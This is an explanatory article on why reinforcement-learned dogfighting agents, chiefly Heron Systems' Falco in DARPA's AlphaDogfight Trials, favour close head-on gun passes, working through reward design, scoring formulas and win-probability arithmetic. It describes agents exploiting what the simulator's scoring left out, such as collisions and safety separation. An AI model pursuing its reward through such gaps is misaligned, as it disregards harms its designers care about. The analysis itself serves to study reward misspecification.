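# Why reinforcement-learned air-combat agents take high-risk manoeuvres

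## How a combat agent is trained, and what counts as a high-risk manoeuvre

An air-combat agent is a computer program that flies an aircraft in combat against another aircraft. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known result, in which an agent from the company Heron Systems beat a US Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in August 2020, in a simulated contest set up by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Such agents often fly in ways that human pilots learn to avoid. They attack nose to nose, pass very close to the opponent and keep shooting while the opponent can shoot back. This could be recklessness, sound tactics or the result of something missing from the score, and distinguishing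 these explanations requires some terms from machine learning and fighter flying.

### A dogfight as a learning problem

A dogfight is air combat close enough for the pilots to see each other's aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the simulated version used to train Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up in the contest. Two simulated F-16s start in the air. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers giving its own position, velocity, orientation, fuel and remaining health, and the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and health. The numbers are exact, and the agent never loses sight of the opponent. It responds with an action, here a throttle setting and positions for the three controls that roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft. The simulator then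 calculates how both aircraft move, and the cycle repeats. An episode is one complete fight. It ends when either aircraft's health reaches zero, or in a draw after 300 seconds.

The agent also receives a reward at each step, a number that in the contest simulator reflected the damage it had done to the opponent. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In these systems the policy is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, without showing the network examples of good turns. Progress can be slow at first. The agents at the first trial in November 2019 had trouble just flying the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the contest's final.

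Training does not maximise the reward at any one moment. It maximises the return, the sum of all rewards to the end of the episode, with each reward shrunk according to how far in the future it lies:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its original value. The same policy earns different returns in different fights because starting positions and opponents vary, so training has to aim at some summary of those returns, usually the average. In *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) describe the goal as finding the policy with the greatest expected sum of discounted rewards, where "expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes.

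Designers choose the reward, and their choices vary. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), which deals with fights beyond visual range, one part of the reward is +1000 for a victory, −1000 for a defeat and 0 for anything else. A success-rate objective gives 1 for a win and 0 for every other outcome, so a defeat scores the same as a draw. When rewards arrive only at the end, a beginner that loses every fight gets the same number every time and has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore often add reward shaping, which is extra reward during the episode for things that tend to lead to a win, such as pointing the nose at the opponent. DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University hosted the contest, warned that this extra reward tends to encourage behaviour its designers did not intend. It also narrows the range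 of solutions the agent can find, because the designers have written part of the solution in advance.

The agent also needs an opponent. Scripted opponents are enough to begin with, but many developers turn to self-play, in which the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. In the version that DeMay and colleagues built, which needs no demonstrations from human pilots, the newest agent fights a store of its predecessors. Once it wins a large enough share of those fights, a copy of it joins the store and training continues against the enlarged collection.

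### Noses, tails and the head-on attack

Two angles and a distance describe most of what matters in a gun fight. The first angle runs from the attacker's nose to the target and is zero when the attacker points straight at the target. The second is the aspect angle. Air Education and Training Command's *Employment Fundamentals T-38C/Introduction to Fighter Fundamentals (IFF)* (2009), a US Air Force manual for new fighter pilots, measures it from the target's tail to the attacker's position. An attacker directly behind the target has an aspect angle of 0 degrees, one level with its wing has 90, and one straight ahead of its nose has 180. A high aspect angle is therefore a sign of danger, because it puts the attacker roughly where the target's gun points.

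The contest simulator reduced the gun to a weapon engagement zone, a region ahead of the nose in which the opponent counts as being hit. Pope and colleagues give its shape as a cone 2 degrees wide that reaches from 500 to 3,000 ft. To score, then, an agent had to hold its nose within 1 degree of the opponent. The cone is only about 17 ft across at its near end and about 105 ft at its far end. The simulator fired no bullets. It drained the opponent's health for as long as the opponent stayed in the zone, at a rate per second of

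$$\frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

where $d$ is the distance in feet. That comes to 1 at 500 ft, 0.4 at 2,000 ft and nothing at 3,000 ft, so a close shot does much more damage than a distant one. The simulator also had a hard deck at 1,000 ft, a minimum altitude that stands in for the ground. An aircraft that sank below it lost the fight, whether or not anyone had hit it.

Human pilots want to be behind the other aircraft. A fixed gun fires where the nose points, so the safest place to attack from is one the opponent's nose cannot easily reach. Pilots call the best such place the control zone. Air Education and Training Command's manual puts it between 2,500 and 4,500 ft from the target, inside a cone behind its tail, and DeMay and colleagues describe it as the area from which a pilot can counter any defensive move and stay in control. The defender has to turn through a large part of a circle before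 it can shoot back, and the attacker can turn with it meanwhile. The manual teaches students to get to the control zone first, then check distance, angle and closing speed, and move in for the shot only if all of these look right. Otherwise, they stay in the control zone or go back to it.

In a head-on attack, the attacker gives up that protection. Each aircraft is in front of the other's gun at the same distance, so in the simulator both lose health at the same rate whenever each has its nose within 1 degree of the other. The outcome then depends on how steadily each holds its aim. Benjamin Bell, the lead developer of Heron's agent, told Aviation Week that in many of its fights with the Lockheed Martin agent, both were doing damage and Heron's agent pulled ahead in the fractions of a second when the other's aim slipped.

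In Air Education and Training Command's manual, both fighters are moving at more than 400 miles an hour. At that speed, two aircraft closing nose to nose cross the whole zone, from 3,000 ft down to 500 ft, in about two seconds, which leaves little time to get the shot right. If neither turns away, they collide less than half a second later. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which had its own agent in the contest, called the face-on shot difficult to carry out and not typical of fighter pilots. The shot may still be worth the risk for an aircraft with clearly better aim.

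### Two rules from practice fights

US pilots practising against each other follow rules that prohibit much of this. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) sets a minimum separation of 500 ft between aircraft in air-to-air manoeuvring, and 1,000 ft at night, in bad weather and for some students. It also requires an attacker to break off any gun attack at an aspect angle above 135 degrees once the range is under 9,000 ft. This allows shots from behind and from the side, but not from within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose. Since the simulated gun in the contest reached only 3,000 ft, every hit from that sector would have broken the rule in a real practice fight.

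The limits exist because crews must assume that the other pilot does not see them and may do something unpredictable. A U.S. Navy training guide contains the same 500 ft bubble and prohibits head-on gun attacks. The Air Force also prohibits unrestricted manoeuvring below 5,000 ft above the ground, five times the height of the contest's hard deck.

These are rules for training. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering*, another guide for students, notes that in a real fight the right distance for a head-on pass depends on the adversary and its weapons. The contest simulator included neither the 500 ft limit nor the 135-degree limit, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, told Aviation Week that the agent's aircraft and the human pilot's both violated them routinely. But the pilot, whom the organisers identified only by his call sign, Banger, thought that years of obeying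 the rules had still left him uncomfortable with near-collisions and high-aspect gunshots, and that the agent could exploit this. The agent had no such history. Its breaches show that nobody had put the limits into its training environment; they don't show that it would break limits it had been trained with.

### Three things called aggression

"Aggressive" turns up in most accounts of these agents, and it can mean any of the following:

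1. The agent accepts a higher chance of its own loss than it needs to.
2. The agent breaks safety rules, such as the 500 ft separation.
3. The agent takes an early shot when it could have worked for a better position first.

A head-on gun attack can be early, break a rule and carry a high risk of losing all at once, which is probably why people confuse these properties. They don't always occur together. If an agent has better aim than its opponent, shooting head-on at the first pass may well lower its risk of losing, because a long turning fight gives the opponent more chances. That shot is still early and still breaks the 135-degree rule. A shot from level with the target's wing at 2,000 ft is early but legal, and Air Education and Training Command has a student exercise for a high-angle gunshot followed by a getaway. An agent that approaches patiently from behind, then closes too fast and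 slides past 200 ft from its target, breaks the separation rule without shooting early. An agent that declines every early shot against an opponent with better aim, and loses more often as a result, runs a high risk, though hardly anyone would call it aggressive.

Designers can also address one of these without addressing the others. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a larger reward for a kill the further behind the target the agent is, which discourages early head-on shots. A separate penalty for being destroyed addresses the agent's own survival. Neither term penalises passing within 500 ft.

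Published accounts use "aggressive" loosely. When Pope and colleagues compared 13 versions of their agent, they called the versions with the most wins by gunfire the most aggressive. The version they entered in the final had the most such wins, 183 in 300 test fights, but also the fewest losses, 57, so gun wins seem to reflect skill at least as much as willingness to take risks. Elsewhere, the same paper uses "aggressive" for a policy that takes the most damaging shots and may leave itself open to a counter-move, and also for a policy that works hard to evade. The contest's commentators, whom Aviation Week quoted, called Heron's agent "hyperaggressive" for manoeuvring hard from the outset to get high-angle gunshots, by which they mostly meant that it shot early.

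Calling an agent aggressive describes only its pattern of manoeuvres and does not imply emotion. Its policy runs the same kind of calculation in a head-on pass as in level flight. For a human pilot, by contrast, aggressiveness is an attitude. Air Education and Training Command lists it beside pride, desire and knowledge, and warns that too much of it can override good judgement.

### Risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents

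The standard training objective is risk-neutral, even if an agent trained on it keeps flying into the opponent's gun. It depends only on the average of the agent's reward, not on the spread. Given a choice between a certain return of 0.6 and a gamble that returns 1 with 60% probability and otherwise 0, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. A risk-seeking agent takes the gamble, and would still take it if the odds were slightly worse. A risk-averse agent takes the certain 0.6.

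Some training methods, including the one Pope and colleagues used, add a bonus for varied actions so that the agent keeps trying new ones. The bonus rewards variety in the agent's actions rather than in the outcomes of its fights, so it is not risk-seeking in the sense used here.

A risk-neutral agent can fly dangerously if its reward leaves out a serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that close head-on passes earn an average return of 0.70 in a simulator and patient attacks from behind earn 0.65. The agent learns the close pass. Suppose also that 2% of these passes would end in a collision between real aircraft, that the simulator ignores collisions, and that the designers would value a collision at −10. With that penalty included, the close pass is worth about 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. An agent retrained on the corrected reward would switch to the patient attack, though it would still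 be risk-neutral. A risk-seeking agent might keep making the close pass. One can't tell the two agents apart from a recording of a single fight. One has to read the reward, or change it and see whether the behaviour changes.

Pope and colleagues list two ways for an aircraft to lose in the contest simulator: taking gun damage and flying below the hard deck. They do not list colliding with the other aircraft. Gorton and colleagues point out that a fighter pilot may also have to weigh resource use, the danger of detection, and general safety. If the reward and the simulator both leave out one of these factors, the agent has no incentive to account for it.

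## The AlphaDogfight Trials: what the winning agent did and what the scoring paid for

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. The trials preceded Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme that would put such software into real aircraft. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) lists eight teams that had less than a year to build their agents. They ranged from a four-person firm to large defence contractors. Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, won with an agent called Falco.

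### The contest and its results

At the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought only opponents that Johns Hopkins had programmed. The third trial ran online from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day the agents again fought the Johns Hopkins opponents, and on the second they fought each other, 20 fights to a match, from starting positions that ranged from good to bad. The second day counted for 80% of the score that decided which teams advanced, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). The best four teams met in a knockout on the third day, again with 20 fights to a match, but every fight began from a neutral position, in which neither aircraft had an advantage.

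Falco beat Aurora Flight Sciences' agent 17–2 in its semi-final and Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco had 213 kills and 16 deaths across all its fights with other agents, so it lost about 7% of the fights that produced a winner. That is a low rate for an agent with a reputation for playing chicken, though the rate was 20% against Lockheed Martin's agent, its strongest rival.

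Later that day Falco fought Banger, a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot who had graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, as Trevithick reported in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020). The five fights took about ten minutes. Falco won the first four with quick kills at the merge, the point where two fighters meet and pass each other. Banger changed tactics for the fifth, turning hard out of Falco's plane of motion. He escaped the early shots and drew the fight out into a long turning contest at 9 G (nine times the force of gravity), but still lost. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counted 15 valid gun uses by Falco over the five fights and none by Banger.

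Five fights are a small sample. An agent that won only 55% of its fights would win all five about one time in twenty. But Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0 at the event, so luck is a poor explanation for the agents' advantage over human pilots in this simulator.

Falco's tactics looked much the same against software and against Banger. It immediately turned towards its opponent, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it sometimes came within 100 ft of a collision. Some fights ended in a single pass. Falco could also fight conventionally. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that in some fights Lockheed Martin's agent or Banger avoided the head-on pass, and Falco then got behind them and fired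 from there.

### What a head-on pass was worth

In the contest, a hit from $d$ feet away did damage at a rate of $(3000 - d)/2500$ per second, whether it came from straight ahead or from behind. The rate was 0.2 per second at 2,500 ft and 0.8 at 1,000 ft.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of $v$ feet per second, and one of them keeps its aim perfectly from 3,000 ft down to 500 ft, where the weapon engagement zone ends. It spends $1/v$ seconds on each foot of that approach, so the total damage is

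$$D = \frac{1}{v}\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000 - x}{2500}\,dx = \frac{1250}{v}$$

At 1,760 ft/s, which is two aircraft flying at 600 mph each, $D$ comes to 0.71. A slower pass does more damage because the target spends longer in the zone:

| Speed of each aircraft | Closing speed | Time in the zone | Damage down to 500 ft | Damage if the attacker breaks off at 800 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mph | 1,173 ft/s | 2.1 s | 1.07 | 0.83 |
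| 500 mph | 1,467 ft/s | 1.7 s | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 600 mph | 1,760 ft/s | 1.4 s | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Whether 0.71 was enough to destroy an aircraft depends on how much health it started with. Pope and colleagues, who give the formula, do not give that number. A later and separate dogfight simulator, in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024), starts each aircraft at 1. If the contest did the same, a single perfect pass could kill only at closing speeds up to 1,250 ft/s, or about 425 mph for each aircraft. One remark by Pope and colleagues hints at a lower figure. Some of their training fights ended one step after the first hit, and one step, a fiftieth of a second, can do at most 0.02 of damage. (Some of those aircraft may have hit the hard deck instead.)

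Pope and colleagues write that in most fights of the final, their agent did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, and Falco came out of it with only a little health left. This suggests that one exchange took roughly all of an aircraft's health, whatever unit the damage was measured in.

In the same fights, Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7% more shots than Falco, but from farther away on average, so each did less damage. It tended to break off inside 800 ft to set up for the next exchange, while Falco kept closing in. Under the formula, the range from 800 ft to 500 ft is only 12% of the zone's depth but accounts for 23% of the damage available in a perfect pass. When both aircraft are close to destruction at the end of an exchange, a difference of that size can easily decide who wins.

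The formula still gave no advantage to shooting from the front rather than the rear. A full head-on pass does damage at an average rate of 0.5 per second and lasts about two seconds or less. An attacker 1,750 ft behind its target does damage at the same rate for as long as it can stay there, and the target can't shoot back. But the attacker first has to get there against an opponent trying to prevent it, whereas a head-on shot may be available within seconds of a neutral start.

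### What cost nothing

Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". Several concern things that would have serious consequences in a real aircraft but had none in the simulator.

The scoring didn't penalise near-collisions, but it didn't directly reward them either. Damage stopped at 500 ft, so a pass at 100 ft earned nothing extra. However, the scoring rewarded keeping the nose on the target all the way down to 500 ft, which at a closing speed of 1,760 ft/s leaves 0.28 seconds before the aircraft meet. The training rules require an attacker to miss by 500 ft. To do that from a collision course at the same closing speed, against an opponent that flew straight on, it would have to begin a 9 G turn more than 3,000 ft away, which is beyond the range of the gun. A simulator that enforced the separation rule would therefore probably have eliminated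 Falco's favourite shot at these speeds, even without the separate limit on shot angle. Other designers have penalised closeness at least to some extent. In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, an aircraft that comes within 10 metres of its opponent counts as crashed.

The scoring didn't penalize steep shot angles either. Javorsek described routine violations by both Banger and Falco, so the limits constrained neither side, and the two differed in what they had learned before. Banger thought the training rules had left him with habits the agent could exploit, and the Navy commander in The War Zone offers some support for this view. Because the rules prohibit gunshots from the forward quarter, most pilots aren't in the habit of attempting them as they approach the merge.

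Habit probably held Banger back, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Falco also beat seven teams' agents, which had no habits from years of following peacetime safety rules. The Navy commander doubted that a human pilot would gain much from the shot anyway. He estimated that the pilot has around three seconds to track the target, judge the shot, fire and avoid a collision.

Several other costs were missing:

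- A pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine, which the Center for Public Integrity gives as one practical reason for the 500 ft rule. In the contest, the fight was already over by then, so the winner never had to fly through the debris.
- Damage short of destruction didn't affect the result. Falco could finish a fight with almost no health and still get a full win.
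- The simulated gun had no trigger, and the simulator's list of quantities includes fuel but no ammunition. Nor did the shooter have to aim ahead of a moving target, as a pilot does with real bullets.
- Overloading the airframe may have been free. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who later managed the programme for DARPA, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the simulations in which AI beat human pilots had no rules on how "not to break the airplane". Developers added them before the live flights. He was describing the programme as a whole, so this may not apply exactly to the contest.
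- Hard turns took no toll on anyone's body. The Navy commander once held 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap.

The last of these may have helped Banger more than Falco, because high-G turns exhaust a human pilot but not an agent. Banger flew from a chair, and according to Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, the 9 G turns of the fifth fight, his best, would have exhausted him in a real F-16.

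### The safety limit that did count

The hard deck, unlike the 500 ft bubble, was part of the contest, but Heron's agents still had trouble with it. Heron's Benjamin Bell told Aviation Week that in earlier trials they were "hard-decking almost 50% of the time in defensive situations", when the opponent had the upper hand. For the third trial, Heron focused on eliminating hard-deck losses. Bell did not explain what the team changed.

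Banger tested the fix in the fifth fight by taking the combat down to the minimum altitude, apparently hoping that Falco would fly too low, but it didn't. Not all the other teams had solved the problem, since one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Given this history, adding a 500 ft limit to the simulator probably would not have been enough on its own. Hitting the hard deck meant losing the fight, the heaviest penalty in the contest, yet Heron's agents kept doing it until the team worked on that problem specifically. One possible reason is that an agent in a bad defensive position is likely to lose anyway. If a crash is penalised no more than being shot down, a low escape that usually fails may still be its best option. Too little practice at low altitude would produce the same losses, and Heron's public statements don't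 establish which was the cause.

### Scoring or aim

Falco may have attacked head-on because the scoring rewarded close frontal shots, or because its exact aim and perfect information made those shots worth the risk for it.

The scoring alone can't explain why the winning agent kept seeking head-on attacks. All eight teams had the same damage formula, yet Lockheed Martin's agent, which also took head-on shots, broke off earlier. Two aircraft that aim equally well are equally likely to win a head-on pass, so an agent needs some advantage over its opponent in those two seconds for the attack to be worth seeking repeatedly.

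Bell attributed Falco's steady aim to the way it controlled the aircraft, using about 10 commands a second when many competitors seemed to be using 50. He said after the contest, in remarks quoted by Tech Monitor, that Heron had wanted control that was smooth and fast enough for high-aspect shots. Falco also had perfect information about its opponent. The simulator gave Banger some help, including an icon that pointed towards Falco when it was out of view, but he still had to read the situation through a headset. DeMay and colleagues call this advantage unrealistic. Darcey agreed that Falco had a great advantage over the human, and said the point had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

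Accurate aim alone doesn't explain the head-on attacks either. An equally accurate agent that had to stay 500 ft away from its opponent would have had to give up most of the head-on pass and find its shots elsewhere. Most likely, accurate aim made the attack worthwhile, and it stayed worthwhile because some of its risks carried no penalty. One could test this by retraining Falco with collisions counted as losses, and separately with noise added to its information, to see which change made the head-on attacks disappear. Heron does not appear to have published either experiment.

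Falco's alternative to the head-on pass was a longer fight, and Pope and colleagues say that whenever their Lockheed Martin agent survived the first exchange, it could generally gain the better position and keep it. Darcey remembered Falco winning some of those longer fights. Both were describing their own side's work, so their accounts should be discounted somewhat. But if Pope and colleagues are right, a patient fight was more dangerous for Falco against that opponent, and the alarming head-on pass reduced its chance of losing.

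The bet was also better against an opponent that did not adapt. The contest did not allow agents to learn during the event. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021) reports that in early 2021 a gamer named Sungho, who had won an online dogfighting tournament, played five fights against Falco. He lost the first several and then shot it down once, the first kill by a human. Heron credited him with a human ability to learn in real time that AI did not yet have, and said a best-of-seven would have been interesting. One kill is weak evidence, but it suggests that Banger's 5–0 defeat overstates how well Falco would have done against a pilot with more time to study it.

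### What Heron disclosed about its reward

The contest's scoring is public, but Falco may have trained on a different reward, because each team could write its own. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports Bell saying that Heron intended to publish some details of its learning process later that year. No such paper seems to have appeared, so we have to rely on what the developers said in interviews.

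Darcey told Overt Defense that the reward was very simple and depended on the angle between Falco's nose and the target, the distance to the target, and "some other things built off of that". Heron never told the agent to shoot at the merge. Darcey thought the tactic had emerged in the company's league of training opponents, once ordinary manoeuvring began to end in draws. Bell told Sandboxx News that the agent placed equal emphasis on damaging the opponent and minimising its own risk.

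These two descriptions can both be true. Darcey's "other things" might include the angle from the opponent's nose to Falco, which would penalise being in the line of fire. But neither man gave a formula or any weights, so nobody outside Heron can determine whether the training penalty for being shot down was as large as the reward for a kill, whether partial damage to Falco counted, or how heavily Falco discounted later rewards.

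We can't tell from recordings of the fights how highly Falco valued its own survival. An agent that valued survival highly and had excellent aim would attack head-on in this simulator, and so would an agent with worse aim that hardly valued survival at all. Bell said that Heron could adjust Falco to give its own safety a higher priority, but that doesn't tell us what priority Heron had given it.

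Bell's most specific remark about risk was that if the agent sees a 51% chance of a kill as it heads into a neutral merge, "it's going to take it". The 51% was probably an illustration, not a measured threshold. Taken literally, though, it means the agent will enter a head-on pass with a 49% chance of not getting the kill, which includes some chance of being shot down.

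## Why maximising the chance of winning makes an agent accept danger

A success-rate objective rewards behaviour close to what Bell described as taking any 51% chance of a kill. Only wins score, so the average score over many fights is the probability of winning. Training therefore pushes the agent towards whichever policy wins most often, regardless of what happens in the fights it doesn't win.

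Suppose that one policy wins 50% of its fights and draws the rest, while another wins 51% and loses the rest. The second scores higher because only wins count, even though it loses the aircraft in 49% of its fights and the first never does. An advantage of half a percentage point in wins would have been enough. The agent is risk-neutral and accepts this danger because its reward for a fight it doesn't win is the same whether the aircraft survives or is destroyed.

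### What a loss has to cost

In a less extreme case, again with invented numbers, the agent can either attack head-on or spend longer manoeuvring for a position behind its opponent.

| Policy | Win | Loss | Draw | Score if only wins count | Score with +1, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack head-on | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Manoeuvre for position | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

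If only wins count, the attack is better by 0.10, even though it makes the agent six times as likely to lose. If a loss costs as much as a win earns, manoeuvring is better by 0.15. To find where the choice flips, let a loss cost $c$, measured in wins. A policy with win probability $W$ and loss probability $L$ then scores $W - cL$, and the two policies tie when

$$0.60 - 0.30c = 0.50 - 0.05c, \qquad c = \frac{0.10}{0.25} = 0.4$$

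The attack is worthwhile only if $c$, the value of the agent's aircraft measured in wins, is less than the increase in the chance of winning divided by the increase in the chance of losing the aircraft. Here those increases are 10 and 25 percentage points, so $c$ must be below 0.4. Under a success-rate objective $c$ is 0, so any increase in the chance of winning makes the attack worthwhile.

Designers can get the same effect by giving credit for draws. Adding $c$ to all three scores and dividing by $1 + c$ keeps the ranking of policies the same and makes a win score 1, a loss 0 and a draw $c/(1+c)$. The +1, 0, −1 scoring is therefore equivalent to giving half a point for a draw, and the tipping point of 0.4 is equivalent to giving about 0.29 of a point.

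Risk aversion in the usual sense, where each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the last, wouldn't make the agent more cautious. A success-rate objective has only two possible rewards, 0 and 1, so the policy with the higher chance of success has the higher expected utility however risk-averse the agent is. Risk aversion can affect the agent's choice only if the objective gives deaths and draws different rewards.

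All of this depends on draws being possible. If every fight produces a winner, then $L = 1 - W$, and the policy that wins most also loses least. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward for two-player fighting games that gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. Without draws, its average is $2W - 1$, which ranks policies the same way as a success-rate objective. The −1 for losing can change the agent's choice only if some fights end without a winner.

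Penalising losses can also produce an agent that won't fight. *TABX* (2026) presents a simulator for battles between teams of agents, with a final reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It reports that the negative reward often leads agents to avoid combat. When time runs out, the healthier team wins, and if both teams are equally healthy, the agents' own team loses. The designers added this tie-break to discourage agents from merely surviving, but it also removes most of the protection the penalty gave. Once every draw counts as a loss, the average reward is $2W - 1$ again, and in the example above the head-on attack once more scores highest, 0.20 against 0.

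### When both aircraft go down

A head-on pass can also end with each aircraft destroying the other. *ACE*, Greco's master's thesis from the 2024–25 academic year, trained pairs of agents to fight each other in simulated F-16s and compared two ways of rewarding them. The first is zero-sum, so a kill adds a fixed amount to the shooter's reward and subtracts the same amount from the victim's. If both make a kill in the same step, both get 0.

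Any zero-sum reward that treats the two sides alike has to do this. After a double kill the two agents are in the same situation, so they should get the same reward, and the only two equal numbers that add up to zero are 0 and 0. A fight in which nobody fires a shot gets the same score for the same reason. (In Greco's version a quiet fight may not come to exactly 0, because each ordinary step also pays a small amount to the agent in the better position and charges it to the other.)

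A second invented example shows what follows:

| Policy | Only the opponent destroyed | Only the agent destroyed | Both destroyed | Neither destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack head-on | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Manoeuvre for position | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 |

If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and any other outcome 0, attacking scores 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 and manoeuvring scores 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. Attacking therefore ranks higher, even though the agent's aircraft goes down in 45% of fights instead of 5%. Two-thirds of those cases are double kills, which score 0.

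To make a double kill cost something, the designer has to give up the zero-sum rule and put separate prices on the two aircraft. Let the agent earn 1 whenever the opponent goes down and pay $c$ whenever its own aircraft does. The attack destroys the opponent in 75% of fights and manoeuvring does so in 25%, so the two tie when

$$0.75 - 0.45c = 0.25 - 0.05c, \qquad c = \frac{0.50}{0.40} = 1.25$$

The penalty for the agent's own death, $c$, must be more than 1.25 times the reward for a kill before manoeuvring scores higher. At $c = 1$, a double kill nets to zero, so manoeuvring still scores 0.20 against 0.30, as before.

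Greco's second reward is non-zero-sum, and its main rewards and penalties are equal in size. The agent gains 250 for destroying the opponent and loses 250 for being destroyed, while it gains 30 for a hit and loses 30 for taking one. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), which describes missile fights in another simulator, uses +200 and −200. Similarly, the reward in a team fight may not reflect losses. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, a two-against-two fight that runs out of time is a draw if both teams have the same number of survivors. The outcome part of the reward is then 0 whether each side has lost one aircraft or none.

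Greco's reward does discourage risk more near the ground. At low altitude it reduces the reward for a kill but not the penalty for dying. Below roughly 1,790 metres, by his formula, the penalty for dying is more than 1.25 times the reward for a kill. Leaving the permitted altitude band carries a penalty of 5,000, equal to the reward for 20 kills. An agent trained on this reward therefore has a strong incentive to avoid the ground but, at normal fighting altitudes, little incentive to avoid losing its own aircraft to destroy another.

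Greco chose the non-zero-sum reward because it gave "a more effective learning signal", not to make the agents careful. In ten test fights, the agents trained on the zero-sum reward landed no shots. With the non-zero-sum reward and the same information, one agent landed an average of 6.7 shots per fight and its opponent 2.5. After longer training, the averages were 15.0 and 1.7. When Greco withheld information about the opponent, the zero-sum agents again landed no shots.

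These results suggest that the reward alone may not predict behaviour. On paper, a zero-sum reward favours trading one aircraft for another, yet Greco's zero-sum agents barely fought. He suggests that they either failed to reach firing positions or settled into avoiding a decisive loss. The reward determines which policy is best, but training may stop far short of that policy. Greco's result tables for these fights count rewards and landed shots but not double kills, so the thesis shows how a reward can ignore mutual destruction without showing that agents learned to seek it.

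### The same objective when ahead and when behind

A success-rate objective gives survival some value, because an aircraft that has gone down can't win later. Going down lowers the agent's chance of winning by 90 percentage points if that chance was 90%, but by only 5 points if it was 5%. The agent therefore has a strong reason to protect the aircraft while it is winning and almost none once the fight is going badly.

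Suppose a damaged agent can keep fighting, with a 5% chance of winning and a 95% chance of dying, or try to escape, with no chance of winning, a 90% chance of a draw and a 10% chance of dying. If only wins count, it should keep fighting. By the earlier rule, the tipping point is 0.05/0.85, so a penalty for losing equal to 6% of the reward for winning would be enough to make escape the better choice.

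Gambling theory has a precise version of this pattern. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who makes repeated even-money bets until they either reach a target or go broke. The gambler cares only about the chance of reaching the target, which makes this a success-rate objective. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, compares two ways to play. In timid play, the gambler stakes $1 at a time. In bold play, they stake everything they have, or as much as they need to reach the target if that is less. For a gambler with $4 who needs $8, Siegrist's formulas give:

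| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of reaching $8 with bold play | With timid play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 84% |

At bad odds every dollar staked loses money on average, and timid play stakes many more dollars. With a 40% chance of winning each bet, timid play takes about 13 bets on average and bold play takes one, so the casino's advantage applies over more bets. At good odds each dollar staked gains money on average, so playing longer helps the gambler. Dubins and Savage proved that bold play is optimal when each bet is unfavourable, and Sheldon Ross proved that timid play is optimal when each bet is favourable (Pontiggia, 2005, *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities*).

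In air combat, a long turning fight against a better opponent resembles a series of small bets at bad odds, and a head-on pass resembles one large bet. The theorem suggests that the weaker fighter should look for the single pass and the stronger one should avoid it. This depends on the odds of each bet rather than on who is leading, so even a gambler with only $1 should make small bets if the odds are good.

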